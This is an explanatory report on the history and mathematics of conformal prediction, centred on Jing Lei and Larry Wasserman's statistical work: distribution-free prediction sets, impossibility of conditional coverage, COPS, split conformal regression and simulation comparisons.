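# Jing Lei and the revival of conformal prediction in statistics and machine learning

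## What conformal prediction is and where it stood in 2011

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a margin of error to the output of any predictive model. The user picks a probability, say 90%, and the method uses data to compute a prediction set, which is a set of values that contains the next outcome with at least that probability. The set is usually an interval if the outcome is numerical, and a list of labels, ideally a short one, if the problem is classification. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever distribution the data come from, and it holds at every sample size. Computer scientists at Royal Holloway, University of London, devised the method in the late 1990s. Jing Lei, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), took it up in 2011 with his colleague Larry Wasserman, and over the following years they and their co-authors recast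 it for statisticians.

A model trained on past house sales outputs one price for the next house, but a buyer who relies on that price also needs to know how far off it may be. Textbook statistical methods give an interval based on assumptions about the errors, typically that they follow a normal curve. If those assumptions are wrong, a 90% interval may not contain the true price 90% of the time. Neural-network classifiers output a probability for each label, but Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that these numbers may be "arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy".

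### Ranks and exchangeability

Conformal prediction replaces a model of the errors with one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the data points does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are tiles pulled from a bag without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. A series with an upward trend is not exchangeable, because its large values tend to come last.

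The simplest case uses no model. Suppose there are 19 past observations, and the user accepts an error rate α of 0.1. Under exchangeability, the twentieth observation is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 20, so its rank is 18 or lower with probability 18/20, or 90%. A rank of 18 or lower means that the new observation is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 old ones, so all values up to that one form a valid 90% prediction set. Ties can only raise the probability. For n past observations, the cutoff's position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up; here ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The formula uses n + 1 because the ranking includes the new observation. With eight or fewer past observations, the position exceeds n, and the only upper bound that guarantees 90% coverage is infinity.

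*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) uses 19 numbers that students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber produced around 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. In increasing order, they are 10, 12 (twice), 13, 14, 15 (twice), 17 (five times), 18 (twice), 19 (twice), 20 and 22 (twice). The 18th smallest is 22. The students' next number was 16.

Most applications pair an outcome Y with features X, such as a house's price and its floor area. If C(X) is the prediction set for a case with features X, the guarantee reads

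P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage, because the probability averages over all cases and over the past data. A method can satisfy it while covering easy cases 99% of the time and hard ones far less often. The 90% figure also may no longer apply once the user has seen the prediction set. For example, Shafer and Vovk classify an iris as one of two species from its sepal length, which is the longest in a sample of 25. With one of their scores, the prediction set at two-thirds confidence is empty, so the user can see that it is wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows the method to err in a third of cases.

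### Full conformal prediction

To use a model, the method ranks conformity scores instead of the raw values. A conformity score measures how well a data point agrees with the others. A residual, the gap between an outcome and the model's prediction for it, serves the same purpose with the sign reversed, since a large residual means the point fits badly.

The obvious shortcut would be to fit the model to the past data, collect the residuals and widen the next prediction by their 90th percentile. It fails, because the model has already adapted to the past points and has never met the new one. The old residuals are too small, and the new one is not exchangeable with them. Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, cures this by putting the new case into the fit with a guessed outcome:

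1. Pick a candidate value y for the new outcome and add the pair (x, y) to the n past points as if it were real.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 points.
3. Compute the residual of each of the n + 1 points, ignoring its sign.
4. Find the fraction of these residuals that are at least as large as the candidate's own.
5. Keep y if the fraction exceeds α, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat for every candidate. The values that remain are the prediction set.

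The procedure can be applied to Czuber's numbers with the average of all 20 values as the "model". If the candidate is 24, the average is 16.9. The candidate lies 7.1 away from it, and the farthest of the old numbers, 10, lies 6.9 away. The candidate is therefore the worst fit of the 20, and its fraction is 1/20. If the candidate is 23, the 10 is the worst fit, and the candidate's fraction is 2/20. At α = 0.05 the method discards 24 and keeps 23, and the full set is the integers from 10 to 23. At α = 0.1 it also discards 23 and 10, leaving 11 to 22. R. A. Fisher's classical interval, which assumes normal data, contains the same integers at the 95% level, so dropping the assumption did not make the set larger here. The example favors the method, however, because the urn numbers are close to normal, and for normal data the average is the right thing to compute.

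The proof of coverage takes a few lines. One of the candidates is the true outcome. When the procedure tests it, the enlarged data set consists of n + 1 real, exchangeable points. The fit treats them all alike, so their residuals are exchangeable too. By the rank argument, the procedure then discards the true outcome with probability at most α. Its decisions about the false candidates affect only the size of the set.

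That is why overfitting cannot break the guarantee. A model that overfits shrinks every residual, including the true candidate's, so the ranking stays fair. In the extreme case, the model passes exactly through every point, whatever the candidate, and all residuals are zero. Every candidate then ties with all the others, and the prediction set is the entire number line, which contains the true value but tells us nothing about it. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about scores that are pure noise, which yield a random selection of labels just large enough to give the required coverage. The quality of the model affects the method's efficiency, meaning how small the sets are. The one condition on the fitting is that it must not depend on the order of the data. Some implementations of support vector machines, a kind of classifier described below, violate this condition, and Shafer and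 Vovk recommend shuffling the data first.

In its original form, conformal prediction takes a lot of computing time because it refits the model for every candidate value of the outcome, and a numerical outcome has infinitely many. Even on a grid of 200 candidate values, prediction sets for 1,000 new cases take 200,000 fits. For an average or a least-squares line, algebra avoids the repeated fits. No such shortcut exists for a model that takes hours to train, but a faster version of the method, published in 2002, fits the model only once, on part of the data.

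### Royal Holloway, 1996 to 2009

Conformal prediction grew out of the theory of randomness and the support vector machine, as Vladimir Vovk recounts first-hand in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025). Vovk had studied in Moscow under Andrei Kolmogorov, who had worked out what it means for a finite sequence to look like a typical random one. At a conference in Barcelona in 1995, Vovk met Alex Gammerman, who was about to head the computer science department at Royal Holloway and wanted to start a machine-learning group there. Gammerman's first two hires were Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, and the three talked through the summer of 1996. Vovk had considered the assumption of independent, identically distributed data too narrow to take seriously, but Vapnik made it so habitually that he often did not mention it. Under that assumption,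 Kolmogorov's theory can be applied to prediction by asking which label for a new object makes the completed sequence look typical. The theory's measure of typicality is uncomputable, so the group needed a practical substitute.

In his inaugural lecture in December 1996, Gammerman presented a scheme based on support vector machines. Gammerman (2025), in *Machine learning*, reprints the lecture with later remarks. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and the support vectors are the data points, usually few, that fix the boundary. The user labels the new point "black" and fits the machine, then labels it "white" and fits the machine again. If the black label turns the point into a support vector, and only 5% of all points are support vectors, then black is a poor guess, and the user can predict white with 95% confidence. This is full conformal prediction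 with a crude score that takes one value for support vectors and another for all other points.

The group tested it on handwritten digits from the US postal service, telling 2s from 7s. *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, reported that the procedure made five errors on 100 test digits and left one undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. The new procedure gave a measure of confidence but was less accurate, and the group went on to combine the ordinary machine's predictions with the new confidences. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999) set out the general method in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*. They complained that machine-learning algorithms output only "bare predictions", and presented a framework that could use other scores. Vovk dates conformal prediction proper from that paper.

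Nearly everything the group wrote over the next decade was addressed to machine-learning researchers. In 2005 Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, of Rutgers University, gathered the theory in a book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. On the book's website, they describe conformal prediction as a method "recently developed in machine learning". Gammerman and Vovk presented it as an addition to existing algorithms in *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (2007), a lecture to the British Computer Society that machine-learning experts then discussed in print. The 2008 tutorial appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

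Conformal prediction was also designed for a setting in which most statisticians did not work. Shafer and Vovk state that they developed it for on-line prediction, in which cases arrive one at a time and the forecaster learns each outcome before predicting the next. Its "most novel and valuable feature", in their words, is that the share of wrong predictions settles near α in the long run, even though successive predictions rest on overlapping data. This holds because the errors are independent when ties are broken at random. Marginal coverage of a single prediction, which later users came to treat as the main result, does not by itself guarantee this.

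Statisticians had used ranks since the 1940s to build "tolerance regions", sets that capture a stated share of future observations without assumptions about the distribution. The Royal Holloway group knew this work. In the 1998 paper, Gammerman and colleagues remarked that their scheme covered a nonparametric prediction procedure by the statistician Don Fraser, and a year later they contrasted "bare predictions" with a 1970 book on the subject by Irwin Guttman. Conformal prediction added the freedom to use any learning algorithm as the score.

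The group did try to reach statisticians. Vovk and Gammerman (1999) presented a two-page paper, *Statistical applications of algorithmic randomness*, to the International Statistical Institute. Ten years later, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2009) published a full article, *On-line predictive linear regression*, in the *Annals of Statistics*, a leading statistics journal. They observed that most statistical research still started from a complete sample, and that the theory of regression had "greatly underused" the bare assumption of independent, identically distributed data. Even this article used the on-line setting.

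### Lei and Wasserman

Wasserman was well placed to notice the method because he was a professor in both the statistics and machine learning departments at CMU. His first published use of it seems to be *Frasian Inference* (Wasserman, 2011), a four-page comment on an article by Don Fraser. Fraser had argued that Bayesian probability statements are often correct less frequently than their stated probabilities imply. Wasserman agreed and offered a repair for prediction, taken from the 2005 book. It adds a candidate value to the data, computes the Bayesian predictive density from the enlarged data set, and uses that density as the conformity score. Wasserman wrote that "validity is guaranteed; only efficiency is in question," meaning that the prediction sets keep their coverage even with a bad prior or a wrong model, but are larger than they would be with a good prior.

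The formula printed in Wasserman's comment has a small error, since it leaves the candidate value out of its own ranking. This hardly matters in a large sample, but it does in his example, which has two data points and an α of 0.05. When the candidate is counted, two data points are too few to exclude any value at that level. Wasserman does not say how he came across the book or mention that Fraser's early work was a precursor of the method.

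Lei arrived at CMU the same year. He took his doctorate in statistics at Berkeley in 2010 and is now a professor at CMU, according to the biographical note to *Uncertainty Quantification with Nonparametric and Black-Box Models*, the abstract of his invited Medallion lecture for August 2024. He received the American Statistical Association's Noether early-career award in 2016, became a Fellow of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in 2021, and shared the association's Leo Breiman Junior Award with one other statistician in 2023.

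The first joint work appeared as a preprint in November 2011, with James Robins of Harvard as the third author. In *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*, Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011) presented the method as part of a line of statistical work running from Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald in the 1940s through Fraser and Guttman in 1956. Their review of related work also shows how little statisticians had done with conformal prediction itself. The only works it cites on the method are the 2005 book, the 2008 tutorial and the 2009 *Annals* article, all by the Royal Holloway researchers and Shafer. They mentioned the method's sequential origins in one sentence, then considered a fixed sample of n observations, without features, and one more to predict. Because the method already guaranteed coverage, they spent most of the paper on how close its sets come to the smallest possible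 ones.

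## Small sets and conditional coverage: the papers of 2013 and 2014

A method can have exactly 90% marginal coverage for every distribution and still be useless. For example, it could ignore the data and randomly output the entire number line with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. The CMU group therefore asked how small conformal prediction sets can be, and whether their coverage holds for each kind of case or only on average. Lei, Robins and Wasserman addressed size in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets* (2013), the published version of their 2011 preprint. Lei and Wasserman brought in features and addressed case-by-case coverage in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression* (2014).

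### The smallest set

For a known distribution with density p, the smallest 90% prediction set is a density level set. It contains every value y at which p(y) ≥ t, with the threshold t chosen so that these values have a total probability of 90%. Any other 90% set leaves out part of the level set and replaces the lost probability with values where the density is lower, which takes more room. For a standard normal distribution, the level set runs from −1.645 to 1.645. If the density has two peaks, the level set may consist of two separate intervals.

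In practice the density is unknown. A kernel density estimator approximates it by placing a small bump on each data point and averaging the bumps:

p̂(u) = (1/(nhᵈ)) Σ K((u − Yᵢ)/h).

Here K is the shape of the bump, d is the number of dimensions, and the bandwidth h sets the bump's width. Statisticians had long used level sets of p̂ as prediction sets, but without guaranteed coverage at a given sample size. Lei and colleagues guaranteed coverage by using the estimated density as the conformity score in full conformal prediction. A candidate stays in the set unless its estimated density ranks among the lowest.

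Done literally, this takes a new density estimate for every candidate. The authors avoided that with what they call the sandwich lemma. Let j be (n + 1)α, rounded down, and let c be the height of p̂ at the data point with the jth-lowest height. Adding a candidate y to the data adds one bump, which peaks at y itself and so raises the estimate there at least as much as anywhere else. If y already stood at height c or above, it still ranks above the j lowest points, and the method keeps it. If it stood far enough below c, the extra bump cannot close the gap, and the method discards it. "Far enough" means more than ψ/(nhᵈ), where ψ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of K. The conformal set therefore lies between two ordinary level sets:

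{y : p̂(y) ≥ c} ⊆ conformal set ⊆ {y : p̂(y) ≥ c − ψ/(nhᵈ)}.

The outer set needs only one density estimate. Since it contains the conformal set, its coverage is at least as high. Its lower density cutoff can make it larger, but the difference in cutoff is small in one dimension. For 1,000 standard normal observations, a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.3, the cutoff drops by 0.0013 from roughly 0.1.

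The sandwich also made the method's efficiency easier to analyze, because statisticians already knew a good deal about level sets. Lei and colleagues measured error as the volume of the region where the prediction set and the ideal set disagree. In the usual case, in which the density is neither flat nor very steep near the cutoff, they proved that the error shrinks at the rate

(log n / n)^(β/(2β + d)),

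where β measures the smoothness of the density, roughly the number of derivatives it has. This matches the best possible rate for a level set whose cutoff height is known in advance, so having to estimate the cutoff does not slow the method down. The authors called the result "near optimal" because for some less common densities their bound has a second term that they could not show to be necessary.

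Only this result depends on smoothness. If the density has jumps, or if the data have no density, as with rounded measurements, the sets may be larger than necessary, but their coverage still holds. A badly chosen bandwidth also enlarges the set without affecting coverage, because too narrow a bump makes the estimate spiky and too wide a bump blurs it. The authors proposed trying several bandwidths on half of the data, picking the one that gives the smallest set, and computing the final set from the other half, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

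In one of their simulations, two overlapping normal clouds form an L in the plane, and the ideal 90% set has an area of 28. The conformal set's area averaged 35.6 with 100 data points and 31.1 with 1,000. With 100 points, the inner set of the sandwich, which corresponds to the older methods, covered only 86.1% of new points. The conformal set covered 88.6%, short of the guaranteed 90% by more than the reported simulation error. They describe the coverage as excellent and do not discuss the shortfall. With a third dimension added, the ideal volume was 62, and the conformal set averaged 109 with 100 points and 74 with 1,000.

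Later researchers have mostly studied set size by experiment, as *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) observes. Theoretical work has to restrict the problem. Lei and colleagues assumed a smooth density, while *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) allows any distribution but compares the result only with sets of a chosen shape. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) identified the best score exactly. They considered all methods whose coverage holds for every exchangeable distribution. They proved that, for any given distribution and sample size, the method with the smallest sets on average is a conformal predictor that scores each point by the inverse of the conditional density of Y given X. Nobody knows that density in practice, but without features it is the density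 that the 2013 score estimates.

### Right on average, wrong for some

When a prediction uses features, a small prediction set can be a bad one. In Lei and Wasserman's example, a feature X and an outcome Y are independent standard normal variables. Since X carries no information about Y, the sensible 90% prediction interval for Y is ±1.645 for every X. But the smallest set that contains the pair (X, Y) with 90% probability is a disc around the origin, with radius r = 2.146, the solution of 1 − exp(−r²/2) = 0.9. To predict Y at X = x, the user takes the vertical slice of the disc at x, which runs from −√(r² − x²) to √(r² − x²).

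| Value of X | Slice of the disc | Coverage of the slice | Coverage of ±1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.146 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | ±1.899 | 94% | 90% |
| 1.5 | ±1.535 | 88% | 90% |
| 2 | ±0.778 | 56% | 90% |
| above 2.146 | empty | 0% | 90% |

The disc has 90% marginal coverage because high coverage at common values of X makes up for low coverage at rare ones. This can be unacceptable when the predictions are about people. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of all patients but for none under 25.

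A prediction band is the collection of prediction sets for all values of the features. If the distribution is known, the ideal band at each x is the level set of the conditional density whose cutoff gives 90% coverage at that x. In the example, this gives ±1.645. Lei and Wasserman used the ideal band as their benchmark and asked how close a method could come to it without knowing the distribution.

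### Why conditional coverage is impossible

The obvious demand is conditional coverage,

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(x) | Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α,

for every distribution and almost every x. Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can meet it when the features are continuous. The trouble arises at non-atoms, values that have zero probability of occurring exactly, such as a floor area measured to unlimited precision. There, a method with distribution-free conditional coverage has to output infinitely long sets.

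The proof alters the distribution in a tiny region around x. Suppose there are 1,000 data points, each with a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the region. The chance that any of them does is then about 0.1%. Inside the region, the proof makes Y uniform between −B and B for some enormous B. The method must have 90% coverage under the altered distribution too, and a set that contains 90% of a uniform range of length 2B is at least 1.8B long. But about 99.9% of samples contain no point from the region, and these samples are equally likely under either distribution. The method's sets must therefore be about as long under the original distribution, however well-behaved it is. Since B can be as large as we like, no finite length is enough.

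Vovk deserves equal credit for this result. Lei and Wasserman posted it first, in the preprint *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, in March 2012. Later that year, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved what he called "a version of" their lemma and acknowledged building on their proof. He extended it to classification, where any given label must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With ten labels and 90% coverage, the set contains at least nine of them on average.

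Vovk's statement is also more accurate. Lei and Wasserman state in their lemma that the sets are infinitely long with probability one, which is slightly too strong. A counterexample is a method that outputs the empty set if the first of ten past outcomes is strictly the smallest, and the entire line otherwise. Its conditional coverage is at least 90% for every distribution, yet for continuous outcomes its set is empty a tenth of the time. Their proof assumes coverage for each past data set separately, while their definition averages over past data sets. Vovk put the probability of infinite length at 1 − α or more, and noted that this bound cannot be raised, because a predictor can choose at random between the entire line and the empty set. The practical conclusion is the same, since the average length is infinite either way.

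The obstacle is the requirement that coverage hold for every distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact conditional coverage if the errors are normal with constant variance.

### Local coverage and COPS

Lei and Wasserman's way out was to divide the feature space into cells A₁, A₂, … and require coverage within each:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ Aⱼ) ≥ 1 − α for every j.

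They called this local validity, but this report calls it local coverage. It equals marginal coverage when a single cell holds all cases, and approaches conditional coverage as the cells shrink. Local coverage is achievable because a cell, unlike a single point, has positive probability, so past cases fall into it repeatedly. The user runs conformal prediction within each cell. But the cells cannot be too small, because at 90% coverage the prediction set for a cell with fewer than nine past cases is the entire number line.

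Vovk and colleagues had already introduced the idea of calibrating groups separately in 2003, as Mondrian conformal prediction, and a later review, *Conformal Prediction* (2020), classes Lei and Wasserman's construction as a special case. In 2012, Vovk showed the benefit on a collection of 4,601 emails. With a target error rate of 5%, ordinary calibration gave error rates of 3.6% on legitimate messages and 9.1% on spam. Calibrating the two groups separately gave rates of 5.1% and 5.2%. Lei and Wasserman added a way to shrink the cells as data accumulate, with a proof that the resulting band approaches the ideal one.

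They named their estimator COPS, for "conformal optimized prediction set". It divides the feature space into equal cubes, estimates the density of Y within each cube, and uses that density as the conformity score, with the sandwich approximation to avoid refitting. As before, they use half of the data to choose the cube width and the bandwidth that make the sets small. Local coverage holds for every distribution and sample size. If the conditional density is smooth and changes gradually with x, COPS also approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows.

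The authors tested the method on a textbook data set of about 400 cars, predicting miles per gallon from horsepower. The textbook's linear model first converts the outcome to gallons per mile to make the relationship roughly linear. Its 90% band had about the right coverage overall but was too wide for weak engines and too narrow for powerful ones. The conformal band, with horsepower divided into eight ranges of about 50 cars each, adapted its width without this conversion. A band from quantile regression, which estimates the upper and lower limits directly, looked similar and a little smoother, so the conformal band's advantage over it was the coverage guarantee rather than the shape. Shape is more of an advantage when outcomes fall into two clusters. In recordings of a macaque's neurons, the conformal bands left gaps between ranges of likely voltages, while the single interval from quantile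 regression included those gaps.

The rate at which COPS approaches the ideal band shows where it stops being practical. With d features and smoothness β, the error at the worst value of x is of order

rₙ = (log n / n)^(β/(β(d + 2) + 1)).

The exponent comes from balancing three errors. Cubes of width w blur differences between values of x, which adds an error of about w. Bumps of width h blur the density of Y, which adds about h^β. Each cube holds only about nwᵈ data points, so random error adds about √(log n/(nwᵈh)). Setting all three equal to rₙ and solving gives the formula. Lei and Wasserman proved that, in the usual case, no other estimator has a better rate over the same class of distributions, so the slow rate is due to the problem rather than to COPS.

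With β = 1 the exponent is 1/(d + 3). Going from 1,000 to 100,000 data points then multiplies the error by about 0.36 with one feature and 0.73 with ten. To halve the error, n/log n has to grow 16-fold with one feature and 8,192-fold with ten. The authors wrote that the bands are "not suitable for high dimensional regression problems", and their later papers took a different approach to such problems.

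### Between marginal and conditional coverage

Local coverage holds only within the cells that the user has chosen. Barber and colleagues sought a broader guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, whatever defines the group. If δ is 10%, a crude way to get this is to run an ordinary method at 99.5%. Even if all its errors fall on one group with a tenth of the population, that group's error rate is at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. The intervals are much wider than 95% intervals need to be, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better when the features are continuous.

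Barber and colleagues again limited the groups, considering collections such as all balls in the feature space, each containing patients similar to one another. How good the intervals can be depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points from which its members can pick out every possible subset. Near-optimal intervals are possible under suitable conditions if this dimension is small compared with the number of data points, but the crude solution can again be the best available if it is more than about twice that number. Their procedure computes the interval each group would need and uses the widest one for any case that belongs to several groups. The procedure may be hard to compute, and using the widest interval makes the results conservative.

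Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a more practical method. They started from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

E[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. The user chooses a smaller class of functions. Constants alone give marginal coverage. Functions that equal 1 inside a group and 0 outside it give coverage for each group, and unlike Lei and Wasserman's cells, the groups may overlap: a patient can count as a woman, as a smoker and as someone over 60. Where ordinary conformal prediction has one cutoff for all scores, this method fits a cutoff that varies with the features, including the new case in the fit with a guessed score.

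For any finite list of groups, the method of Gibbs and colleagues gives coverage of at least 1 − α in each group. If the scores are continuous, the excess over 1 − α is at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population. With 10,000 data points, 20 groups and a share of 10%, that is at most two percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues count Lei and Wasserman's paper among those with "at most weak asymptotic guarantees", which slightly understates the guarantee for COPS, since its coverage within each cell is at least 1 − α at every sample size. The impossibility result also limits their own method when the class of functions is rich enough to single out any neighborhood of x. In that case, the method instead estimates how far coverage departs from the target.

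## Sample splitting, regression and label sets: the papers of 2015 to 2019

COPS needs many past cases in every cell of the feature space, so it can't be used on data with dozens of features. Full conformal prediction can use a model built for such data, but it refits the model for every candidate outcome. In 2013 Lei, Wasserman and their colleague Alessandro Rinaldo used split conformal prediction, which fits the model only once.

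### Fitting the model once

For n past cases, with n even, split conformal prediction has five steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves.
2. Fit the model to the first half.
3. For each case in the second half, the calibration set, compute the residual, ignoring its sign.
4. Find the kth smallest of these residuals, where k = ⌈(n/2 + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and call it d.
5. For a new case, output the model's prediction plus or minus d.

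With 200 past house sales, the calibration set has 100 houses, and a 90% target gives k = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91. If the 91st smallest residual is $30,000, every new prediction gets a margin of $30,000 either way.

The model was fitted without the calibration houses or the new one, so their 101 residuals are exchangeable. By the rank argument, the new residual is among the 91 smallest with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. The proof treats the fitted model as a fixed function, so the result holds even if the model is wrong, overfitted or dependent on the order of its training data. However, the model is fitted to only half of the cases, and a different random split gives a different interval.

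The method comes from Royal Holloway. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, by Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, described the same steps in 2002 and proved the coverage guarantee. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. They tested the method on 506 Boston house prices, using 382 for fitting, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this for 100 random splits. At the 90% level, their intervals had a median width of $9,500, compared with $7,500 for a full conformal method. At the 99% level, their intervals were narrower, at $15,600 compared with $18,800.

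The CMU group first used splitting for data in which each observation is a curve, such as a child's height over time. In *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data*, Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2013) wanted a band that contains an entire new curve with a chosen probability. Because they could not try every possible curve as a candidate outcome, they summarized each curve by a few coefficients. They estimated the density of these coefficients from half of the curves and used it as the conformity score for the other half. The guarantee applies to the summary of the new curve, which may omit some of the curve's detail. The 2020 review *Conformal Prediction* called the approach "not a complete solution", though its authors knew of no other conformal work on curves.

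Lei and colleagues credited the splitting idea to the Royal Holloway group's 2005 book. They also found a case in which splitting has a benefit besides saving time. The k-means algorithm summarizes data by k centers, and a point's distance from the nearest center can serve as its residual. In full conformal prediction, a very distant candidate point becomes a center itself. Its residual is then zero, so the method includes it in the prediction set, which is therefore unbounded. Splitting fixes the centers before considering any candidate, so at the 90% level the set is bounded whenever there are more than 20 data points.

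### What the 2018 regression paper added

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, applied both versions of the method to regression with many features, sometimes more features than cases. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the paper in 2018. They described split conformal prediction as a simple and powerful method that "seems to have been overlooked". They cited the 2002 paper as a source for the method, but where they set out the algorithm they credited it only with "similar ideas" from the literature on on-line prediction. The 2002 paper deserved more credit, because its algorithm is the same one and was designed for a fixed training set. Statisticians working on high-dimensional regression had overlooked this version, but its inventors had not, since Vovk's 2012 paper on conditional coverage was about it.

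Lei and colleagues credited the lower bound on coverage to Vovk and presented an upper bound as new. If no two residuals are equal, coverage is at most

1 − α + 1/(n + 1) for full conformal prediction, and

1 − α + 2/(n + 2) for split conformal prediction.

The second bound follows from the rank argument. With n/2 calibration cases, coverage is exactly k/(n/2 + 1), and rounding k up adds less than 1/(n/2 + 1), or 2/(n + 2). For the 200 house sales, the bound is 91.0% and the exact coverage is 90.1%. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021), a later paper on curves, states the exact probability.

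The 2002 experiments used 99 calibration houses and a 90% target, so by the same arithmetic coverage should have been exactly 90% on average, apart from ties. Papadopoulos and colleagues reported between 93.6% and 97.7% for their three versions of ridge regression with plain residuals, and took this to confirm that the method was valid. But the surplus is too large to be chance, so the experiment probably differed in some way from the algorithm as described.

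An upper bound on coverage does not guarantee short intervals, so Lei and colleagues compared the length of their intervals with that of two ideal ones. The first uses the fitted model and the exact distribution of its errors. The second, the "super oracle" interval, uses the true regression function μ, which gives the average outcome at each x, and the exact distribution of the noise around it. They assumed that the noise has the same distribution at every x, with a density that is symmetric around zero and does not increase with distance from zero.

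Under mild further conditions, the length of the split interval approaches the first ideal if the model is stable, meaning that fits to fresh samples settle near some fixed function, even a wrong one. For the same result, full conformal prediction also requires that changing one outcome barely changes the fit. If the model is consistent, meaning that it approaches μ as data accumulate, the split interval approaches the super oracle's in both length and position, and its coverage approaches 90% at nearly every x. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the assumption of equal noise everywhere excludes the distributions used in its proof.

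A model's error has only a small effect on the ideal length. Let q be the half-width of the super oracle's interval and qₙ that of the other ideal. Then

|qₙ − q| ≤ (M/2r) · E[(μ̂(X) − μ(X))²],

provided that the expected squared error on the right is small enough. Here μ̂ is the fitted model, M limits how steeply the density of the noise's absolute value can change, and r is a lower limit on that density near q. Because the error enters squared, a modest error costs little. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the model's own error is normal with standard deviation 0.1, the half-width rises from 1.645 to 1.653.

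The basic split interval is equally wide for every case, so it is wider than necessary when an outcome is easy to predict. Lei and colleagues divided each residual by an estimate of the typical error at that x, then multiplied d by the same estimate to build the interval. In a simulation of 1,000 cases whose noise grew with x, this reduced the average length from 1.247 to 1.105, while coverage stayed near 90%. It also evened out the coverage, which had been too high at small x and too low at large x. They presented the technique as their own extension, but Papadopoulos and colleagues had already scaled residuals by a predicted error in 2002. On a data set about queues in banks, that earlier version cut the median width at the 95% level from 0.39 to 0.28.

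They were less successful at removing the randomness of the split. One can split the data N times, compute an interval at level 1 − α/N for each split, and keep only the values that all N intervals contain. This preserves the guarantee, but they proved that, for sufficiently stable models, the combined interval is wider than a single split's interval with probability approaching one. They therefore recommended a single split.

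Another addition, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) inference, measures how much a feature matters by fitting the model with and without it and comparing the prediction errors. A rank test on held-out cases then gives a confidence interval for the median increase in error when the feature is left out. In one simulation with 200 cases and 500 features, only five features affected the outcome. The lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, selected those five and 12 others. The LOCO intervals were well above zero for the five and around zero for the other 12. These results describe the particular model fitted to the first half of the data. A feature with a near-duplicate can also look unimportant, because the model can use the duplicate instead.

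The group released an R package, conformalInference, with code to reproduce all the paper's results. On his software page, Lei credits the package to Ryan Tibshirani. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and colleagues later wrote a companion package, conformalInference.multi, which handles several outcomes at once and lists Tibshirani as a contributor. *Conformal Prediction Tools in R*, a survey of current software, includes it.

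### The simulations

Lei and colleagues compared conformal intervals with the textbook parametric interval, using a 90% coverage target and averaging over 50 simulated data sets. In Setting A, the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal noise, which is the model behind the textbook interval. In Setting B, the function is nonlinear and the noise is heavy-tailed, so errors are occasionally very large. In Setting C, the function is linear, the features are correlated, and the noise is heavy-tailed with a spread that varies from case to case. Each entry in the table gives coverage, then average length.

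| Simulation | Full conformal | Split conformal | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 cases, 10 features, least squares | 90.4%, 3.53 | 90.5%, 3.84 | 90.0%, 3.48 |
| B, same size and model | 91.5%, 6.59 | 89.8%, 7.38 | 93.3%, 8.71 |
| C, same size and model | 90.4%, 20.6 | 89.6%, 24.9 | 94.3%, 33.9 |
| A, 500 cases, 490 features, ridge regression | 90.3%, 3.35 | 90.7%, 3.38 | 100%, 23.8 |

Where the textbook assumptions hold and there are few features, the parametric interval is the shortest. In Setting C it is longer than necessary, although the size of the gap is uncertain, with standard errors of 4.3 for the parametric length and 2.2 for the split length. With ridge regression the parametric interval is seven times as long as the conformal ones and always contains the true response, so it is badly calibrated for a 90% target. Full conformal prediction took 167 units of time there and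 split conformal prediction took 0.16, a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. The paper does not name the unit.

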